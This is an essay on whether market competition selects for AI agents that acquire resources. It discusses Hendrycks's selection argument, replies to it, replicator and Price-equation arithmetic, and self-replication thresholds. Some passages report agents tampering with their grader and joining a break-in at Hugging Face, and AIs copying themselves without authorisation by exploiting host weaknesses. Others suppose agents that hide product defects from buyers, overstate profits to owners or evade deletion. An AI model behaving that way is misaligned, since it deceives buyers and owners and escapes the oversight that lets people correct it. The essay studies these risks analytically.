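# Does Market Competition Select for AI Agents That Acquire Resources?

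## What would it mean for a market to select for resource-acquiring agents?

Market selection is the process by which competition changes who holds the wealth in a market. Participants that earn more than they spend grow, those that lose money shrink or close, and newcomers copy whatever seems to have worked. Economists have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century, mostly to explain firms' behaviour. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. They can compare suppliers, send emails, place orders and trade shares. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of such agents, though still rare at the time, were already trading million-dollar assets, and warned that the choices of people who deploy and use agents can select for undesirable behaviour.

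A resource-acquiring agent gains and keeps more wealth, computing power or copies of itself than its task requires. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition would favour selfish AI. Whether it would favour resource-acquiring agents depends on which traits vary among the agents, how those traits pass from one agent to another, and what counts as success.

### Variation, copying and unequal growth

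Selection, in biology or in commerce, requires three things. Members of a population must have different traits (variation). Those traits must pass, at least roughly, from existing members to new ones (inheritance). And the differences must affect how fast each kind grows (differential growth). A population that lacks one of these can still change, for instance by chance, which biologists call drift.

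Suppose a few thousand owners, who may be people or firms, each run an AI agent that buys and resells used laptops. An owner decides whether to keep, copy or stop their agent. The agents vary because their owners chose different AI models, prompts (the standing instructions a model works from) and strategies. They differ, for example, in whether they hold out for low prices or pay the asking price and resell quickly, and in whether they pay out their profit every week or spend it all on more laptops. Inheritance happens through copying, when an owner whose agent does well starts a second one with the same configuration and other owners imitate it. Differential growth happens because an agent that makes money has more to trade with the next month, while one that runs out of money, or whose owner tires of covering its losses, stops.

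AI agents differ from firms most in how they are copied. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances. A restaurant chain that opens a second branch must hire new cooks, who may not cook like the old ones, but an owner who wants a second laptop agent just copies some files. The copy starts with every trait of the original, including those nobody noticed.

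Exact copying strengthens inheritance but removes a source of variety. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) matched heredity with imitation, mutation with innovation, and natural selection with positive profits. Some of the innovation in his account happens by accident, when a firm imitates a successful rival imperfectly and the mistake turns out to be profitable. Such accidents should be rarer among AI agents, and new variants probably come mostly from owners who rewrite prompts and developers who release new models.

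### Selection by results

Surveys of businessmen in the 1930s and 1940s had found that many firms set prices by rule of thumb, and when Alchian wrote, economists disagreed about whether this was compatible with a theory built on profit maximisation. Alchian thought that under uncertainty "maximise profit" did not describe a choice, since every action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody can know beforehand which will occur. He also thought that this did little harm to economics, because survival depends on results: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear."

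In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, although no traveller planned anything or changed course. Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* applies the same reasoning to a rise in wages, using firms that start with equal costs and never change their methods. After the rise, firms that happen to employ less labour per machine have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry ends up using less labour per machine, just as if managers had made the substitution on purpose. The example also applies to AI agents, with computing power in place of labour. If the price of computing rises and no owner changes an agent's settings, the average agent still in business some time later will use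 less of it.

So an acquisitive trait can spread even if the agents that have it don't want wealth. Edith Penrose, another economist, objected to Alchian that competition presupposes people who seek profit. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, he replied that she had confused intended profits with realised ones. A laptop agent that reinvests everything because of a default setting its owner never looked at grows as fast as one that chooses the same policy by reasoning. Alchian's criterion is also relative. The fastest runner present wins a race even if all the runners loaf, and a market can likewise select only among the types that somebody has tried.

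Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended the assumption of profit maximisation on other grounds. He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, so it doesn't matter if businessmen deny making the calculations it describes. He wrote that asking them is about as good a test as asking octogenarians how they came to live so long. According to the HET Website, whose account is hostile to Friedman, he also believed that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximise profit. This idea is the root of the market selection hypothesis, the claim that competition leaves only agents that act as if they maximised profit or, in a version for financial markets, as if they held accurate beliefs.

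According to the same history, Friedman repeated the confusion between intended and realised profits. That seems too harsh, since a firm can act as if it maximised profit without intending to. The hypothesis is weaker in its step from "profitable" to "most profitable". Alchian's survivors only have to be better than their actual rivals, so a mediocre firm can last as long as no better firm competes with it. Israel Kirzner raised a further difficulty in 1962. Prices depend on what firms do, so a market full of badly run firms may have prices at which they make money.

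### Three ways to acquire, two things to count

An agent can acquire more resources than its task needs through reinvestment, capture or self-copying. Reinvestment means keeping a larger share of earnings as working capital. Suppose two laptop agents each start with $10,000 and earn 5% a month, or $500. One pays its owner $400 and keeps $100, so its capital grows by 1% a month. The other pays its owner $100 and keeps $400, so its capital grows by 4%. The second agent is no better at trading, and it harms nobody by growing faster.

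Capture means gaining resources at the expense of others. The mild form is hard bargaining. An agent might also exclude its rivals by persuading a parts supplier to stop serving them, or take resources by fraud or by breaking into an account. Self-copying means steering production or spending towards more copies of oneself. A laptop agent that spends its profit on computing time for a second instance does this, and so does an agent that recommends its own model whenever somebody asks which one to install.

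Whether a type of agent has taken over a market depends on whether we measure its share of the agents or its share of the wealth. If ten agents of type A hold $100,000 each and 990 agents of type B hold $1,000 each, type A makes up 1% of the agents but owns slightly more than half of the money. A type can also gain members while losing wealth, for example if an agent divides $10,000 among ten copies that do not earn enough to pay for their own computing time. Fitness, the rate at which a type grows, is therefore well defined only if we specify whether we mean growth in wealth or in the number of agents.

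### From growth rates to shares

For wealth, the rule that connects growth to market share takes a few lines. Let wᵢ be the total wealth of all agents of type i, and let it grow at the rate gᵢ, so that

dwᵢ/dt = gᵢwᵢ.

Write W for the wealth of all types together. The wealth share of type i is xᵢ = wᵢ/W. Total wealth grows at the average of the individual growth rates, with each type weighted by its share:

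ḡ = x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + … + xₙgₙ.

A fraction grows at the growth rate of its numerator minus the growth rate of its denominator. Hence

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

This is the replicator equation. A type's share rises when the type grows faster than the average and falls when it grows more slowly. Veller and Rajpaul (2018), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, credit the rule to Taylor and Jonker and state it for populations that play a game, where fitness is an agent's expected payoff against a randomly chosen opponent. When derived from wealth, the equation is an accounting identity, so it requires no game and holds for any growth rates, including ones that change over time. For the same reason, the equation alone cannot settle whether accumulators win, because that depends on the growth rates, which are the source of all the disagreement.

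Suppose the wealth of reinvesting agents grows by 4% per period and everyone else's by 3%, both continuously compounded, and that the reinvesting agents begin with 1% of all wealth. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows at the difference between the two rates, 0.01 per period. They own half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ 0.01, or about 460 periods. (If the gains arrive in one lump at the end of each period, it takes about 476.) Their share rises slowly at first, from 1% to 2.7% after 100 periods and about 9% after 230. It then rises faster, reaching 50% at period 460 and 91% at period 690.

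How long this takes in years depends on the length of a period:

| Growth advantage per period | Period of a year | Period of a month | Period of a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,595 years | 383 years | 88 years |
| 1 percentage point | 460 years | 38 years | 9 years |
| 5 percentage points | 92 years | 8 years | 2 years |

The columns represent advantages of very different sizes. An advantage of one point a week, compounded over a year, raises the faster type's wealth relative to the slower type's by about 68%, far more than an advantage of one point a year does. Software that trades around the clock shortens the process only if it gains more on its rivals each year.

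Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so the answer is also 460 periods when one type grows by 0.5% per period and the other shrinks by 0.5%. The two cases are very different for the slower type. If it grows at 3%, it never makes a loss and passes Alchian's test in every period, even as its share of the market falls towards zero. If it shrinks by 0.5% per period, it has lost nine-tenths of its wealth by the time the faster type owns half. A claim that accumulators would "displace" other agents could refer to either case, but the other agents are ruined only in the second.

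### When taking pays

The growth rate in the equation is net of all costs. Suppose hard bargaining adds two percentage points to an agent's growth, but the resulting lost customers and legal bills subtract three. The agent then grows one point more slowly than its restrained rivals, and a population of such agents that began with half the wealth would hold 1% after 460 periods. A market with many participants selects against taking that costs more than it yields, however aggressive the agent looks in any single deal.

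This can fail when there are few participants. Suppose every agent grows by 3%, and one of them does something that lowers its own growth by one percentage point and a single rival's by three. With a thousand competitors, the agent loses share, because it grows by 2% while nearly all the others still grow by 3%. If the rival is the only other agent in the market, the agent gains share, because it grows by 2% while the rival doesn't grow at all, even though both would have grown faster otherwise.

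Growth can also depend on how common each type is. Suppose agents trade in random pairs, and the chance of meeting each type equals its share. Two restrained agents each grow by 3%. When a taker meets a restrained agent, the taker grows by 5% and its partner grows by 1%. Two takers wear each other out and do not grow. A population is evolutionarily stable if a few agents of a different type cannot spread in it. By Veller and Rajpaul's test, a population is stable if the common type does better against itself than a newcomer does against it.

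Neither a population of restrained agents nor a population of takers passes the test. A rare taker among restrained agents earns 5% while they earn 3%, and a rare restrained agent among takers earns 1% while they earn nothing. The shares settle at two-thirds takers, where both types grow by about 1.7% per period. Selection can therefore leave a whole market poorer, since everyone would have grown by 3% if nobody had taken anything.

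Small changes to the numbers alter the outcome. If two takers earn 2% against each other instead of 0%, takers do better than restrained agents in any mix and eventually displace them. If courts or customers reduce every taker's earnings by three percentage points, a rare taker among restrained agents earns only 2% against their 3%, so the restrained population is stable.

How owners choose what to copy matters as much. Veller and Rajpaul analysed a rule closer to a knock-out tournament. Agents meet in pairs, and one agent's type takes both places in the next round, with a probability proportional to what that agent earned in the meeting. How badly takers do against one another doesn't matter under this rule, because two takers that meet are always replaced by two takers. If the payoffs are the growth figures from the first version of the example, a taker that meets a restrained agent wins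 both places five times in six. Starting from 1% of the population, takers pass half in the ninth round and continue towards all of it, whereas under growth in wealth they would have stopped at two-thirds. An owner who runs two configurations against each other and keeps whichever earned more is using something like this rule.

### Whose money an agent spends

The consumer agents on sale in late 2026 spend other people's money, whereas the discussion so far has treated wealth as belonging to the agents. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT, can make purchases only through accounts a user gives them access to. OpenAI has also added a payment feature called Wallet. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user adds a card, reviews each purchase and approves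 it with a face or fingerprint check, and the agent never sees the card details. Similarly, users of Meta's rival agent, Muse, choose which apps it connects to and can cut off its access at any time, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

Such an agent has no balance of its own to grow. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advertises that the agent can notice when a television the user bought has since become $300 cheaper, and start a refund request once the user approves. The $300 goes to the user. The agent's earnings can help its configuration spread only if owners decide it is worth keeping. Hard bargaining on the owner's behalf may well help, because the owner keeps the gain. If an agent acquires things at its owner's expense, the owner sees the cost on the bill and has a reason to stop using the agent.

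Computing power is the clearest case so far. Users and OpenAI share the owner's role for Dots: users decide whether to keep them, and OpenAI decides which models they run on. OpenAI calls Dots' work "compute-heavy" and at first offered them only to subscribers paying $100 a month. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing tasks to models that need less computing. OpenAI puts the cost of one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at about a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's on the more challenging everyday tasks. In December it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, citing greater efficiency. Here the pressure was against using more of a resource for each task, and the more efficient configuration reached more people.

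Other businesses also affect which configurations succeed. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. A configuration that would do well with those sellers therefore gains no advantage from it.

Owners may come to control their agents' purchases less closely. OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories of goods or periods of time, according to its statement in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). An owner who let an agent trade laptops on those terms, and left the profits in a separate account, would come close to the model in which an agent's wealth compounds. But an agent with a $2,000 monthly spending limit could buy no more than $2,000 worth of laptops a month,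 however much it had earned, and its growth beyond that point would depend on the owner raising the limit.

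## Why do some researchers expect competition to favour acquisitive AI, and why do others doubt it?

Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies, and between countries, will push people to give AI agents more and more freedom, and that the agents that then spread furthest will be selfish. For example, an owner who caps an agent's spending at $2,000 a month may reconsider when a rival's uncapped agent starts buying up the best laptops. His main critics, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, compare AI developers to dog breeders, who decide which dogs reproduce and have often preferred meek ones.

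### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He bases the second premise on the fact that selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, and he expects AI systems to have all three. They will vary because users adapt them to different jobs and place different restrictions on them. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only that each version resemble the one before, so a model trained from scratch still counts if its developer reuses the data and design of a successful predecessor. Fitness will differ because some systems will sell better or attract more imitators than others.

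He expects owners to loosen their control in small steps. For example, a company gives its AI detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants. After a year of good results, the company stops writing the descriptions and just asks for a new campaign. An agent with a vague task like this can do more with a bank account and the authority to hire people, so companies grant these too. Companies that keep tighter control lose business to their competitors.

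Whether freer agents are also more selfish depends on which restrictions they lack. Hendrycks compares an agent whose rule is never to break the law with one whose rule is not to get caught. The second agent may rarely commit a crime, but it does better when breaking the law is profitable, so on average it outperforms the first. This assumes that the agent judges its risks well and that nobody treats it differently because of its rule. An agent that overestimates its ability to avoid getting caught will lose money on its crimes, and a supplier who learns that an agent follows the second rule may refuse it credit.

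"Selfish" here describes behaviour, whatever the motive. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal, the fluke's next host, is likely to eat the ant. The fluke does this without any intention. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish in the same sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

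Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but also weaker. A bookkeeping program that replaces a bookkeeper is selfish by this standard even if it uses no more resources than the job needs. Evidence that markets favour labour-saving software is therefore not evidence that they favour agents that acquire resources. Hendrycks's history of AI has the same limitation. He describes how competition led developers to replace transparent programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, with far more capable systems that their makers do not fully understand. Developers did give up transparency, a safety property, for performance, but an opaque system need not be acquisitive.

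His list of traits that could help an AI to spread is more relevant. It includes being useful and merely appearing useful. An AI that its operators find inconvenient to switch off will outlast one they can stop easily. An AI that gathers influence and resources may also be better at the job its owner gives it, which gives the owner a reason to keep it.

Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it might do so between AIs and people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and he thinks people will have little to offer AIs that are far more capable than they are. He also considers kin selection. In biologists' standard rule, a tendency to help spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the helper loses. Since r is about zero between a person and an AI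 but 1 between two exact copies of an agent, a tendency to help copies spreads whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people. But his point about reciprocity assumes that AIs no longer need people, who will have plenty to offer as long as owners pay for the servers.

### Selection needs no goal

A better-known argument, instrumental convergence, leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. On this view, an agent seeks resources because they would help with almost any goal it might have. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument.

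In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes several claims that people often conflate: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. The last claim is much stronger, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

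Selection doesn't require any agent to want anything, as the laptop agent with the forgotten default setting showed. Thorstad's point about scruples is a good reply to instrumental convergence, but it doesn't answer the argument from selection, because if scruples slow an agent's growth, scrupulous agents end up with a smaller share of the market, whatever they value. An owner's control over copying matters a great deal for selection but does little to stop a single clever agent that decides through its own reasoning to steal on its first day.

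*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the need of living things to keep maintaining themselves. Natural selection has given animals internal signals that correct their behaviour before it kills them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen thinks a language model has no motive to preserve itself or compete for resources, because it has no body to keep alive and takes its goals from the user's prompt. If he is right, we have less reason to fear that AI systems will scheme for resources of their own accord. But market competition could still favour agents that accumulate resources if doing so is profitable, and a user may prompt an agent to make as much money as possible.

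AI agents can misbehave even when market competition has not selected for misbehaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Market competition had not favoured break-ins over many rounds of copying, so the episode is better evidence about how developers train and contain their agents than about selection.

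### The model Cowen asked for

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion through a string of verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models. He asked for a model that accounts for how people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and most people do not want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include the possibility of giving AIs contracts that reward good work, as people do with employees.

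A small calculation shows why the first consideration matters. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population, in support of his three conditions. Let z measure how acquisitive an agent is. Let w be the number of agents it contributes to the next round, counting itself if its owner keeps it, and let Δz be the difference in acquisitiveness between those agents and the original. A bar marks an average over the population, and E also stands for an average. Then average acquisitiveness changes by

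Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The covariance in the first term is positive if acquisitive agents contribute more agents to the next round than others do, and negative if they contribute fewer. Suppose 20% of agents are takers (z = 1) and the rest are restrained (z = 0). If takers contribute 1.2 agents each on average and restrained agents contribute 1, takers make up 23% of the next round. If takers contribute 0.8 instead because owners dislike them, their share falls to 17%. Hendrycks's three conditions hold in both cases, so they guarantee selection but don't determine whether it favours takers.

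The second term covers changes that happen in copying, for example when a developer retrains a model before releasing the next version. Suppose again that takers contribute 1.2 agents each, but that developers retrain some of these to be restrained. If they retrain more than about 13% of them, the takers' share falls in that round even though owners prefer takers. This correction depends on developers noticing which agents are takers.

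Cowen doesn't discuss how a contract that prevents shirking also creates an agent with wealth that can compound. When an owner cannot see how hard an agent works, the textbook solution is for the agent to pay a fixed fee and keep everything it earns beyond that. If the agent is indifferent to risk, it then works as hard as it would for itself, which is the ideal result Cowen has in mind. But a laptop agent that pays its owner $400 a month and keeps the rest can build up wealth, and it needs savings to cover the fee in a bad month. The contract also has no effect unless the agent's behaviour responds to money.

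Formal models have appeared since, including those of Ely and Szentes and of Harris, which deal with AI that helps to make more AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also models the human side, and finds that people's willingness to act against harmful AIs may not survive selection. If everyone shares the benefits of such action equally, those who leave the work to others do better. Suppose exposing a dishonest agent costs one trader $50 and saves each of 100 traders, including that one, $2. The group would come out $150 ahead, but the trader who acted would lose $48. Customer satisfaction, the safeguard Cowen points to, is therefore weaker when each person bears only a little of the harm.

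### Domestication

In the main reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems may meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations along several scales instead of sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. The scales include how faithfully traits are copied, how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and whether small changes in design lead to small changes in success.

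AI development differs from natural evolution on several of these scales. AI developers borrow freely from rivals, so AI lineages mix more than those of animals, which inherit mostly from their parents. Engineers also replace whole designs at once, while natural evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications. But Boudry and Friederich care most about how far intelligent agents direct the process. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "selection". His three conditions cover every kind of selection, including a breeder's, but his expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

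Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders." Dogs meet all three conditions, yet people have bred many of them for low aggression and obedience. They often kill dogs that attack people, or prevent those dogs from breeding. People who want fighting dogs breed for viciousness instead.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. When the paper appeared, AI systems passed the test because people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by competing in the wild against slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system need not be safe. A military could breed AI systems for lethality and keep full control of their reproduction.

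Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to answer the concern that a ruthless market might override the breeders' wishes. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because customers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would wear down its standards. They admit that AI is harder to understand than these technologies and has far more uses, which makes it harder to regulate.

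The airline and nuclear examples support a narrower claim than the one Boudry and Friederich need. Airline passengers share the risk of a crash, so the customers who pay for safety also benefit from it. Nuclear operators have had strict regulators. Boudry and Friederich say that competition does not erode safety provided that customers' preferences, regulation and liability favour safety. An agent that misleads strangers on its owner's behalf is more like a factory that pollutes a river, because the harm falls on people other than the customer. Hendrycks also makes this comparison.

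### What breeding for profit selects for

Boudry and Friederich name profit alongside customer satisfaction, regulation and safety rules as criteria that cut across blind selection or oppose it. Profit fits badly in this list, because making a profit is itself a way of gaining resources. Suppose four laptop agents produce the following results in a month, and the owner keeps whichever pays the most:

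| Agent | Trading profit | Spent on itself | Paid to owner | Buyers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | $500 | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| Rents computing power for a second copy | $500 | $150 | $350 | $0 |
| Hides worn batteries from buyers | $600 | $0 | $600 | $150 |
| Hides worn batteries and rents some computing power | $600 | $50 | $550 | $150 |

The owner keeps the agent that hides worn batteries. The agent that only spends on itself comes last, as one would expect if breeding protects the breeder. But the agent that both hides worn batteries and spends on itself comes second, ahead of the restrained one. Some self-serving spending can therefore survive if the agent also has a trait that brings in more than the spending costs.

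So breeding for profit roughly selects for docility towards the owner and for whatever behaviour towards everyone else is profitable. That depends on the law and on what other people notice. If a successful complaint about a battery costs the owner $1,000, hiding the wear becomes unprofitable once the chance of such a complaint exceeds 10% a month. Owners with a conscience might also reject the dishonest agent, as Cowen would predict, but they would then earn $100 a month less than owners who use it.

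Domestication does not prevent an agent from accumulating resources when its owner wants it to. An owner who wants a growing business may prefer an agent that keeps its earnings as working capital, and such an agent acquires resources while remaining perfectly obedient.

One of Boudry's readers suggested that the unit of selection is a person together with an AI, so bad intentions and market pressure are part of the process from the start. Boudry replied that people with tools are nothing new and societies have been selecting against fraudsters and predators for thousands of years. This is true, but it moves the safeguard from the owner's preferences to courts, police and reputation, so the comparison with dog breeding gives his argument less support.

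### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) warned about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises in an open environment, much like the difference between domestic and feral animals. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely.

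However, they trust breeders less than Boudry and Friederich do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them. Higher milk yield, for example, doesn't make a cow harder to contain. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping control. This objection is stronger than Hendrycks's because it applies even if every developer wants docile systems and nobody cuts corners. Selecting for one trait also selects for others that tend to accompany it. But the comparison with cattle can't establish how strongly capability and evasion are linked, which is an empirical question.

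The two sides also disagree about how borrowing between AI systems affects their evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that it weakens natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. Open Forum's account compares it to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by copying genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved. A language model might similarly work out which functions it needs in order to replicate, then find code that supplies them. Borrowing does make AI evolution less like animal evolution, but the example of bacteria suggests that it needn't make it slower or safer.

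Boudry published a commentary in the same journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it in July. According to their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), he agreed that the uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. They replied that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. If owners then run it on ten million tasks, they should expect around a hundred.

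In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that such breeding sometimes goes badly, as when new potato varieties turned out poisonous. But a potato breeder's mistake affects one variety and spreads only as fast as people can plant it, while a developer can run a flawed agent in a million places within a day.

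They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AIs could gain leverage over people and, eventually, the means to replicate. Boudry answers that a deceptive moth spreads its genes if the trick works, whereas nothing about a language model's future propagation depends on whether it deceives anyone. His claim about language models seems too strong. If owners keep agents whose reports please them, an agent that overstates its profits is more likely to stay in use and have its configuration copied than one that honestly reports a bad month, whether or not it understands this. Boudry is right, though, that a few misleading answers do not amount to a lineage shaped by deception. That would take many rounds in which misleading owners helped agents stay in use or be copied, and nobody corrected it.

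### When AIs copy themselves

The two camps agree about what would happen if people lost control of copying. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for survival and computing power over many generations and copied themselves without supervision. Boudry also endorses the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The camps disagree mostly about how close such a release is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not result from evolution, but think the abilities make an ecosystem setting possible.

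Ramsey and Tao (2026) hold that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous. The HUN-REN summary notes that the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence. An efficient self-copying system could use up resources people need without being hostile to them or selfish in the everyday sense.

Boudry is somewhat reassured by computer viruses and worms, which have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. Security companies adapt as the malware does, and neither side wins permanently. But in *The Selfish Machine?* he and Friederich had classed most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they have no source of variation. An agent that can rewrite its own code would have such a source, so ordinary viruses are only weak evidence about agents of that kind.

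Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute, because anything less selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Imperfect control can still contain an outbreak. If each escaped copy makes 0.8 further copies on average before somebody deletes it, the line dies out after about five copies. But any copy could be a variant that evades deletion. If one copy in 10,000 is such a variant, a thousand escapes produce about 5,000 copies and a 40% chance of at least one variant. Deleting copies fast enough to cut the average from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers that chance to about 12%. Imperfect control can therefore work for a long time, but it becomes less reliable the more often agents escape.

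It may be hard to tell from the labels alone whether a system has reached this point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether an agent can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist from one version to the next, and whether it has ways to vary. Regulators would also examine what selects among the variants and what the agent can reach, such as web browsers or cloud computing. Developers would record the lineage of each agent's components. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they propose are yes-or-no rules rather than numbers. For instance, developers would have to run agents in isolated environments, and no agent could acquire cloud computing by itself. Such rules may be easier to enforce than a numerical score.

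The laptop agents already have four of the five properties on this checklist. Their settings persist through copying, owners rewrite their prompts, the market rewards some more than others, and they can browse and place orders. They lack only the ability to start new instances by themselves. An owner could give an agent that ability without any break-in, by letting it use its profits to rent computing power and launch copies. By Boudry and Friederich's test, such an agent would be on its way to going feral, even if it obeyed the law and paid its bills.

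## Do agents that save and reinvest more end up owning everything?

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, ended a 1928 paper on saving with a conjecture about a society whose members differ in patience. He expected it to divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." Economists now usually take this to mean that the most patient household eventually owns all the capital. Nobody in Ramsey's society needs to cheat, exclude a rival or drive a hard bargain, so the conjecture is a good test of whether saving and reinvesting alone are enough to end up owning everything.

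### Why the patient keep accumulating

A household with a time-preference rate of 3% a year (a yearly discount factor of about 0.97) saves if its savings earn more than 3% and runs them down if they earn less. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi 2019) explains why households with different rates cannot all keep their wealth constant at the same return. If capital earns 4%, a 3% household grows richer every year while a 5% household spends down its wealth. As the patient household accumulates capital, each extra machine adds less to output, and the return falls towards 3%. At that point the patient household's wealth stops growing, but the return is too low for less patient households to keep their capital.

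The economist Robert Becker proved part of the conjecture in 1980. The households in his model live forever, earn wages and cannot borrow. According to *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013), he showed that this economy has exactly one stationary equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes over time. In that state, the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wages.

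A household that owns all the capital may still account for only a small share of consumption. Suppose 100 households earn equal wages, a third of output goes to capital, 7% of the capital wears out each year, and the most patient household, which owns all the capital, discounts the future at 3% a year. Capital must then earn 10% a year before wear, which makes the capital stock worth three and a third years of output. After replacing worn-out machines, the owner receives a tenth of output as income from capital and consumes 16 times as much as any other household. The other 99 households still account for 86% of all consumption because they earn wages. AI agents don't have wages to live on, since whatever an agent earns by working belongs to its owner, and a laptop agent with no capital has nothing to sell.

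Becker's theorem leaves open whether an economy that starts in some other state ever reaches this one. For models that divide time into periods, economists could prove only that every household except the most patient runs out of capital again and again, though it may rebuild its savings in between. An example by Michael Stern shows that impatient households in these models don't always run out for good. Other researchers found economies that cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. A plausible reason impatient households rebuild their savings is that swings in wages and returns give them a motive to save in good periods for bad ones.

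Mitra and Sorger returned to continuous time, which Ramsey had used. They proved that in every equilibrium the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite date, and that the economy then converges to Becker's stationary state. The theorem does not specify the date. The proof assumes a fixed number of households that live forever and foresee all prices, with one household strictly more patient than the rest. Stern's example is still relevant to real economies, because businesses pay wages and profits at intervals. It suggests that an economy with large enough swings might never settle.

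### A market in bets on a coin

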